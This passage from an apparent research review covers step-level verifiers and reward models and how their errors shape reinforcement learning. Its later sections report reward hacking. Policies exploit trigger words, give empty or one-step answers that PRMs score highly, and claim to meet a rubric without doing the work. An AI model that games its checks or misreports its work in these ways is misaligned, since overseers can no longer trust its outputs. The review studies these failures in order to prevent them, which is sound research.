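The paper contrasts "frontier API" models, which average 70.4, with two groups of "open-source" models, which average about 54. This grouping makes open models look worse than they are, because the API group includes GLM-4.7 and three DeepSeek models, all of which have open weights. The best open model was only three points behind GPT-5.4. The low averages come from smaller or older models, some of which failed by being too strict. QwQ-32B, for example, caught 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones in the same chains, so it scored no better than a verifier that accepts everything.

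MedPRMBench also trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on 6,870 further questions built in the same way. The trained model beat every other verifier, but the others had no such training. It caught 97.5% of the steps with a wrong number, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those that skipped a prerequisite. Open-weight judges of olympiad proofs had similar trouble noticing when a proof left out a case.

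The trained verifier's score may partly reflect how the errors were made. Language models inserted all of them, so a verifier could learn to recognise text that a model inserted. The team argues against this by noting that the verifier caught more errors in reasoning written by experts (81.3%) than in reasoning written by models (69.1%). But a sentence inserted by a model might stand out more among sentences written by a person. Testing the verifier on mistakes that models make naturally on medical questions would be more informative.

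When the team used the verifier to choose among 64 answers to each medical exam question, weighting a majority vote by its scores raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points. Taking the highest-scoring answer was worse than an ordinary majority vote in five of six comparisons.

The paper also reports that medical training carries over to mathematics better than mathematical training carries over to medicine. The medically trained Qwen3-8B scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, up from 10.8 before training, although it had seen no mathematical step labels. But the 10.8 comes from using the untrained model as a PRM, and when Sun and colleagues instead prompted Qwen3-8B to find the first error in words, it scored 59.3. The medical training may therefore have taught the model to express as step scores an ability it already had. A Llama model with the same medical training scored only 25.2.

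### What a label means when experts disagree

An invented test result is a clear error because anyone can check it against the patient's record. Other steps depend on facts outside the question or on a standard that experts apply differently. For example, a model might be asked whether an employer is liable when a delivery driver leaves the planned route to buy lunch and injures a cyclist. In common-law countries, an employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence on the job, but not during a purely personal trip. Experts could disagree about whether the step "The stop was a minor detour, so the employer is liable" is correct.

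To check this step, the verifier has to know the rule and whether it applies in the country concerned, check facts such as how far the driver went, and decide whether a detour of that length is minor. Two competent judges could disagree on that last question.

The label for this step would depend on the developer's labeling method. Under VersaPRM's instructions, a step is bad if it contradicts the answer key, so the label would reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the key. A step is also bad if it takes a lot of effort to confirm, so a correct step that relied on an obscure precedent could be labeled bad.

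*LegalReasoner* (2025) uses real court cases. GPT-4 compares each step with the facts of the case, the court's reasoning and the judgment, and the step gets the lowest of its scores for correctness, progress and potential. A "correct" label means roughly that the step agrees with what this court decided. If the court had decided the point differently, the same step would be labelled incorrect, and a verifier's approval of it would count as a false acceptance.

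With a panel of lawyers, the label would be the majority's view. If two of three thought the detour minor and the verifier rejected the step, as the third did, that would count as a false rejection. In each case the label records agreement with some authority, and TPR and TNR measure how well the verifier predicts that authority. The physicians' agreement rate of 84.7% gives a rough limit on these scores, since a verifier that perfectly copied one physician would still differ from another on about 15% of the steps. Separate labels for the facts, the rule and the judgement would at least show which of them a verifier got wrong.

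*LegalRewardBench* (2026) comes closest to testing open-ended legal answers, but it doesn't use step labels. It covers 41 types of legal task, including free-form reasoning and writing. A model scores the open-ended answers against a rubric, and five master's students in law checked which of two answers was better, using the rubric as their main guide. Similar rubric graders also provide rewards to train medical models. These graders can compare two whole legal essays, but their scores don't show whether a verifier can find the step where an argument fails.

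### Steps taken by AI agents

An AI agent's steps are actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or changing a customer's booking. Many sequences of actions can complete the same task, and a mistake such as deleting a file may be impossible to undo. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 records of agents at work and had people label all 8,509 steps. The tasks include answering research questions, calling software tools and handling customer-service conversations.

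A step gets +1 if it is right and makes progress, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Unlike the rules for Hard2Verify and LeanPRM, this rule gives an agent credit for recovering. In one example, an agent accepts a customer's claim without looking it up, and the step is wrong even if the claim is true, because the agent should have checked.

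Two people labelled each step and agreed 89.1% of the time. They could see labels from the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 and two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' labels matched the final human ones on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the open model was within about five points of the closed ones. None of the three did well, given that labelling every step +1 would match the human labels roughly 63% of the time, based on the benchmark's published proportions. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models and found that they tended to give positive labels and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes.

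Rewarding agents by their share of correct steps could train them to quit hard tasks early. Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the five agents, had a fairly high share because it quit hard tasks before it could make a long series of errors.

Verifiers trained on mathematics have had mixed results with agents. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had verifiers choose between a correct and an incorrect next action in 984 cases, where chance is 50%. Many open general models and PRMs trained on mathematics or web browsing struggled to get more than 55% right. Closed models did much better, but GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had an advantage because they had helped select the benchmark's cases. The small open model Qwen3-4B, trained as a PRM on tool use with GRPO, was the best verifier that the team could run itself. Versions trained by imitation lost 14% to 20% of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds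 of task.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer from mathematics. Its verifier writes a critique of each step after reading the whole record, including its own earlier verdicts and all later steps. Seeing later steps helps it recognise a detour that turns out to be useful, one of the difficulties Lee and colleagues described. On ProcessBench, an early version scored 72.3 with the later steps and 56.3 without them.

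A 4-billion-parameter version of the verifier, trained only on mathematics, found the first error in 47% of records of agents doing household tasks in a simulated home, shopping online and answering research questions. A 14-billion-parameter version found it in 54%. A debugging method built on the closed model GPT-4.1 found it in 45%, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt in 28%. GPT-4.1 is an old model that was also a weak judge of olympiad proofs, so these results don't show that the open verifier would match a current closed model.

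## How verifier errors change what a model learns

A benchmark tests a verifier on a fixed set of solutions. In reinforcement learning, the solutions change in response to the verdicts, so a mistake that was rare at the start can become common if the policy learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. For this reason, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A random error occurs with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error recurs whenever the question or answer has a certain feature, such as a phrase or a format. A policy can learn to produce such a feature in its answers, but random errors have no feature for it to exploit.

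### Random errors and the sign of J

For random errors, the theory is encouraging. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a verifier whose error rates stay constant. They found that the direction of learning depends on one number, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts:

$$J = \text{TPR} - (1 - \text{TNR}).$$

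An exact verifier has a J of 1. A J of 0 means that the verdicts carry no information, and a negative J means that the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a problem, then in the simplest version of the model

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so any positive J makes wrong answers rarer until they disappear. A verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as an exact one, but training ends in the same place. The policy must already produce a correct answer now and then, because at $p = 1$ nothing changes.

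The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to write Python programs. They ran each program on unit tests and flipped some verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Correct programs rejected (%) | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
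| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time, but no run with a noisy verifier caught up with the exact-verifier run in 1,410 updates. Rad and colleagues leave open whether one would with more training. Their theory predicts a permanent loss in performance if training includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J weakens the reward's effect. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

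*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) tested whether more computation closes the gap. It trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with random verifier errors and increased the number of answers per problem. The gap persisted, and the benefit of extra answers shrank quickly.

False rejections also did more damage than false acceptances in that experiment, the opposite of the two runs above with a J of 0.3. The equation allows for both results. False acceptances make the rewards vary more than false rejections do when most answers are wrong, and less when most are right. More variation raises $\sigma$ and slows learning. This could explain the disagreement, because the grade-school problems in GSM8K are probably much easier for these models than the programming problems were for Qwen2.5-3B.

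### Flipped verdicts and wrong answer keys

The best-known evidence that noise is harmless comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They flipped 40% of the rewards, which gives a J of only 0.2, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on mathematics, compared with 75% when the rewards were correct.

In the same paper, rewarding the model only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers, also took it above 70%. Most of the improvement therefore did not require information about correctness. Other models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B, tested in the same paper, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

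Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found more harm from noise, but also ways to reduce it. In one of their experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi, uncorrected noise cut a small Llama model's score on ARC-C, a test outside the training task, from 73.9% to 43.9%. One of their two remedies, the backward correction, replaces the reward $r$ with

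$$\hat r = \frac{r - (1-\text{TNR})}{J}.$$

When 40% of verdicts are flipped, the correction turns an acceptance into a reward of 3 and a rejection into a reward of −2. A correct answer then earns $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one earns $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0$, as they would with an exact verifier. But dividing by J, which is 0.2 here, multiplies the random variation by five. The other remedy, the forward correction, needs only the false rejection rate, which a small language model can estimate by rechecking rejected answers.

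Both corrections assume that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rate on every question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested what happens when particular questions have a wrong answer key. They found that at least 16% of the answers in a dataset earlier work had treated as entirely wrong were right, and removed them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the rest scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than a model trained on correct keys. The loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and it grew with the share of wrong keys. When half were wrong, the forward correction did no better than plain GRPO, even with the true error rate.

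The wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded habits it already had. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. Zhu and Kang found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries. Five larger models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the examples before the corrections than after.

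The drop in performance still varies widely between models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced some correct answer keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong keys in mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%.

### Eight answers in GRPO

Systematic errors can do more harm than random errors that occur at the same rate, as a small example shows. Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a problem and two are correct. With an exact verifier, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$. Now suppose the verifier also accepts three of the wrong answers.

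| Answers | Advantage with an exact verifier | Advantage with three false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| Three wrong, later accepted | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Three wrong, still rejected | −0.58 | −1.29 |

This verifier accepts all correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.5. The six wrong answers get −0.26 on average, compared with +0.77 for the correct ones. If the errors are random, the verifier accepts different kinds of wrong answer in each group, so over many groups only that average matters, and the policy improves, but more slowly.

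If the three accepted wrong answers share a feature that the verifier always accepts, wrong answers with that feature get the same +0.77 advantage as correct ones, and training makes them more common. Once all eight answers are either correct or have the feature, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the policy gets no signal to stop producing the wrong ones.

A false rejection does less damage here. If the verifier rejects one of the two correct answers and makes no other mistake, the other correct answer gets +2.65 and the remaining seven, including the rejected one, get −0.38. Training then discourages one correct answer but doesn't reinforce any wrong ones.

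### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted one kind of error at a time in the checker, trained two small open-weight models for 500 steps, and used the error-free checker to track how often the answers were correct. The table shows the share of new problems each trained model solved in one attempt.

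| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

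The paper sorts these outcomes into three groups. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up close to the accuracy it would have reached with the exact checker. Random errors and systematic false rejections had this effect, though OLMo still trailed by 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well short of that level. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero. Only systematic false acceptances caused plateaus and collapses in these runs.

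Even a very high rate of false rejections only delayed learning. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic, because they could find a way around the error. If a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, the model would learn nothing in that subject.

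The initial rate of false acceptances was a poor predictor of the outcome. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, accuracy plateaued. Accepting near misses on only one side halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This may be because the correct answer is no longer in the middle of the accepted range, which seems to push the policy towards guessing too high or too low.

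### Conditional advantage

The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a way of replying along with each word. With "Certainly", a model began its reply with "Certainly!" and then usually did the sum properly. The checker accepted everything the model wrote, so the model stopped improving but kept the arithmetic skill it had. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such reply gave −33.0534. Training rewarded this habit until the model no longer did the arithmetic at all.

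Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t) = \operatorname{mean}\big(A^{\text{exact}} \mid \text{the answer contains } t\big),$$

where $A^{\text{exact}}$ is the advantage that an exact verifier would give an answer, and the mean covers only the answers with the trigger. In the group of eight, if the trigger appears in one correct answer and one wrong one, $C(t)$ is $(1.73 - 0.58)/2 = 0.58$. If it appears only in wrong answers, $C(t)$ is −0.58. A positive value means that answers containing the trigger tend to be better than average.

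The team then ran 51 experiments with OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Answers containing it before training (%) | Correct answers after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1 | 68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9 | 89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8 | 2 |

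Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. Those with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common, but were harmless if they were rare because the model learned to answer correctly without them. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, which the model ended up repeating instead of solving the problem.

The policy's tendencies therefore matter as much as the verifier's errors. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most of the rules that accepted near misses, while the base models only plateaued under those rules. Calculating conditional advantage also requires a list of possible triggers and an exact verifier, which a developer would use as the reward if they had one.

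How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half of the time, the policy didn't exploit the error. When it accepted them 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered. Majority voting could therefore be risky, because if a judge usually misses a flaw, the majority of its votes can miss it almost every time.

When the exact checker was used on one step in ten, learning was only delayed where it had previously plateaued, but preventing the "python" collapse required using the checker on every second step. In most cases the policy still learned to produce the trigger, but combined it with correct arithmetic.

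### From sums to proofs

These experiments test one error at a time on problems whose answer is a single number. The pattern held for OLMo3-32B, so it isn't confined to the smallest models, although that run lasted only 250 steps. A proof verifier has many weaknesses at once, and they may interact in ways that are hard to predict. When the team combined the "Certainly" rule with the rule against English, Qwen switched to Chinese, so it never used the trigger, while OLMo collapsed. The wider evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters.

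Natural errors can also be less harmful than planted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the roughly three tests that come with each task or about a hundred extra ones. The short test sets made systematic errors, accepting some wrong programs every time they appeared. After 400 steps, the models trained on the short sets scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than those trained on the larger sets. The rate of false acceptances didn't grow, and the untrained model had already produced the same kinds of wrong program.

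A likely reason is that each gap in the tests helped with only one task, so the policy had no general habit to learn. Judges of proofs seem to have more general weaknesses. Omitting a case, asserting an unproved step, or writing in a confident style can get a flawed proof accepted on many different problems. These weaknesses may therefore be more like Egashira's trigger words than like gaps in the tests, but this is an inference, not a result of either experiment.

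### Converting Hard2Verify scores into J

J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, can be calculated from Pandit and colleagues' whole-solution results for Hard2Verify. The last column shows what J would be if the policy learned to write only the kinds of flawed proof that the verifier accepts, and the verifier still accepted the same share of correct proofs.

| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs accepted (%) | J | J if the verifier accepts every flawed proof |
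|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 6.3 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.1 | 20.3 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6 | 22.0 | 0.34 | −0.44 |

The three verifiers' errors aren't random. For example, gpt-oss-120B rejected some valid Putnam solutions every time it graded them. All three verifiers would push a policy towards correct proofs if their errors were random, but we can't assume they will when the errors are systematic. J is also measured on a particular set of proofs, and training changes the proofs a policy writes, so a verifier's J may change during training.

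The arithmetic experiments show that a high starting J offers little protection against collapse. Before training, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's answers, and about 80% of all answers were wrong. The checker accepted every correct answer and, even if all the answers with the phrase were wrong, at most about 16% of the wrong ones. Its J was therefore at least 0.84, higher than GPT-5's on Hard2Verify, but the policy still collapsed.

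Hard2Verify also pools all its problems, so a verifier can get a high J just by telling easy problems from hard ones, as the LeanPRM verifier may partly have done on other benchmarks. For example, a verifier might accept every proof of an easy problem, where 90% are correct, and reject every proof of a hard one, where 10% are correct. With equally many proofs of each, it would accept 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the flawed ones, so its J would be 0.8. But all proofs of the same problem would get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing.

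Reward can rise during training while correctness falls, and the reward curve wouldn't reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens. Suppose the share of a policy's answers that the verifier accepts rises from 50% to 90%, but the flawed share of those accepted answers rises from 20% to 60%. The reward nearly doubles, while the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 36%.

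Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect this from even a complete training record. The verifier would give the same verdicts if every accepted answer were correct, so the record would look the same. The developer needs correctness labels from another source for at least some of the accepted answers. In their experiments, a correction based on such labels reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. For proofs, this would mean having experts read a sample of the policy's accepted proofs throughout training, since the policy may stop writing the kinds of proofs that were labeled beforehand.

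## Models that learn to exploit their verifier

Egashira and colleagues planted the errors in their arithmetic checker, so they knew what a policy could exploit. In training runs with real verifiers, policies have learned to exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward by exploiting the verifier's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The best-documented cases involve PRMs and rubric graders, which score open-ended answers against a written list of criteria.

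### High rewards for unsolved problems

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using an open-weight PRM's score as the only reward. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of eventual success, so the reward was the last step's score. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

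In the Skywork run, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems. In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered every one with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which got a perfect score because nothing in it is wrong.

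Another test in the same paper helps explain this. When the team showed the Qwen PRM the solution without the question, its score fell by just 0.07 on average. A verifier that relies so little on the question is unlikely to detect when an answer fails to address it.

The policy in the Skywork run wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues took its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording was

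$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% remained after the rephrasing, but it can't reflect much improvement in reasoning, because the policy still got nearly every training problem wrong. If the rephrasing garbled some of the mathematics, the 43% is too high. Garbling probably isn't the main cause of the 43%, though, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. The 43% applies only to the Skywork run.

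The experiment also had no run with an exact verifier. The policy could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so even a perfect reward might not have improved it much. The result therefore shows that a PRM's score can rise a long way without any improvement in accuracy, but it doesn't show how much higher accuracy would have been without the PRM's errors.

The team also searched for short strings that would raise a flawed solution's score. These worked very well against the small Skywork PRM, barely worked against a larger one, and failed against the Qwen PRM. Resisting these strings didn't keep the Qwen PRM from being exploited in training.

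### Why summing step scores rewards planning

The way training combines step scores can make a PRM easier to exploit. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this rule is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, because it rewards every high-scoring step, whether or not the step makes progress.

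Suppose a PRM scores steps from −1 to 1 and gives 0.9 to a harmless planning step such as "First, let's list what we know."

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Solution with an error | 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Six planning steps and no solution | 0.9 each | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| One planning step and no solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

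If the scores are summed, six planning steps earn more than a correct solution, and every further planning step adds another 0.9. Cheng and colleagues' method, called PURE, uses the worst step instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an $n$-step solution, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

The steps before the worst step share its score, and later steps get nothing. Extra planning can't raise the score, so training doesn't reward it.

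The paper gives an example from a training run in which a solution had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. With summing, the planning steps got credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, so training would have made the policy plan more even though the solution failed. With a smooth version of the worst-step rule, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the most negative credit.

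Cheng and colleagues then trained three Qwen policies with a PRM built from the PRM800K labels. With summed scores, training collapsed almost at once. With the worst-step rule, the policies did about as well as those rewarded for correct final answers, in only 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also got a reward from the answer key on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

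But the worst-step rule leaves another weakness. In the last row of the table, one harmless sentence scores slightly higher than a correct solution, because every real step risks a lower score. Cheng and colleagues saw policies collapse to writing only one step, or none. They also traced some sudden collapses, which took five updates or fewer, to long, repetitive solutions that the verifier had accepted as correct.

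### Empty answers and single steps

A PRM's training labels seem to determine which of these collapses occurs. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, and the other learned only from the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general open-weight model, assigned to each possible position of the first error. Each PRM then supplied the reward for three Qwen policies under PURE's worst-step rule.

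With the human-label PRM, both 7-billion-parameter policies collapsed within 50 updates, and a smaller one after several hundred. They all ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, and the PRM gave these a reward of about 0.65.

The unsupervised PRM did better. Two policies specialised in mathematics finished training with no sign of reward hacking, and the smaller one ended up about four points more accurate than when the answer key supplied the reward. The third policy, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed in a different way after about 100 updates, writing one correct step and then stopping. Asked for the sum of the solutions of $|2n - 7| = 3$, it wrote only that there were two cases, $2n - 7 = 3$ and $2n - 7 = -3$, and the PRM scored this response at 0.99.

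The two PRMs differed in both their labels and their training method. To separate these causes, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with the ordinary method used for the human-label PRM, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. When Qwen2.5-7B trained with this third PRM, it no longer gave empty answers but put a complete solution into one long step, which was again single-step hacking. This suggests that the labels matter more than the training method, although the test covers only one policy. The paper leaves open why the human labels led a PRM to reward blank answers.

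A complete solution written as one step is much less harmful than a blank, since it can still be correct. But a step-level verifier can then give only one score, which defeats the purpose of scoring each step.

In the same experiments, using the answer key for a tenth of the problems as a safeguard did not reliably improve the final policy or delay the collapse, although it had helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In one run with the human-label PRM, the collapse came sooner with the safeguard.

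These failures matter for proofs because a verifier that only looks for errors would accept a proof that stops after a correct first line. The LeanPRM rule that marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect seemed odd on a benchmark, but it would at least penalise such an answer if used as a reward.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed the wider literature in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and found that PRMs often beat whole-solution scorers at choosing among finished solutions, but that the advantage is less clear when the scores are used as a training reward.

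### Answer checkers that do well on fixed data

Reward hacking can also occur with verifiers simpler than a PRM. Even on closed-form problems, a checker has to decide whether an answer such as "one half" matches the reference answer 0.5. A program with fixed rules often rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, while a language model can judge them more flexibly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the two approaches. The model-based checkers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers, but they were easier to exploit in training, where the reward rose without a matching improvement in the policy.

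The paper recommends using rules wherever they work well, and otherwise combining rules with a model. It found that checkers that output only a score were much harder to exploit than those that reason in text first. This is a concern for proofs, where most of the best judges are generative critics. But outputting only a score does not guarantee safety, since PRMs do the same and policies still exploited them.

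### Rubric graders in medicine and science

For medical advice and scientific explanations, developers often use a rubric in place of an answer key. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might ask whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance and whether it asks about other symptoms. A grader model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share that it meets:

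$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise. These graders judge criteria and not steps of reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about step-level verifiers. They do show what happens when a policy trains against a language model's reading of open-ended text.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how often several graders agreed with the majority of a panel of three closed models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the medical criteria, agreement depended far more on the choice of model than on whether its weights were open. The open-weight gpt-oss-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of the criteria and the closed GPT-5 on 92.6%, while the closed GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% and the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B on only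 61.9%. When Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed, it had nearly always given credit that the panel refused.

The team trained the same Qwen policy with either gpt-oss-120B or GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Field | Share of new credit rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
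| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, new credit reflected less real improvement as training went on. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. With gpt-oss-120B as the verifier, the reward and the panel's score rose together.

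The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They marked a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part, credited content that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the same topic in place of the required point. Crediting implied content resembles the way gpt-oss-120B silently repairs flawed proofs.

A developer may not be able to afford a panel of closed models throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that uses only the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two should narrow as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, changes in this gap closely followed the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the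 grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the grader's own score kept rising.

The stronger grader didn't fully solve the problem. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model to the one trained with that grader. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria reward including something, so a policy can raise its score by adding material, and it loses little if some of it is wrong.

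### Claiming to meet the rubric

A policy can also get a high score from a grader by describing an answer instead of writing one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed this in *OPD Before RL* with an open-weight grader, Qwen3-32B. A small Qwen policy first learned to imitate a larger model's answers to science questions and then trained on rubric scores. One question required deriving a Boltzmann distribution (the probabilities of a physical system's states) under a constraint on how close particles could be. The policy wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's response that contained actual formulas.

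After 600 training steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same grader, Qwen3-32B, mark the flagged answers again with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. So the grader could distinguish a claim from a derivation, but it didn't do so under the ordinary prompt.

Regrading corrected the score after training, when the policy had already learned the behavior. Wang and colleagues didn't test the stricter prompt as a training reward. They prevented most of the problem by changing the stage before reinforcement learning. In that stage, the policy wrote its own answers instead of copying the larger model's finished ones, and the larger model, which had the rubric in its input, showed which words it gave a high probability at each point. After the same 600 steps of rubric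 training, the search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889.

This may be because the larger model wrote its answers to maximise the rubric score, so some of its finished answers contained claims of this kind that the policy could copy. The phrase search could also miss other tricks. In a separate run, a policy learned to write outlines that earned credit without including the required content.

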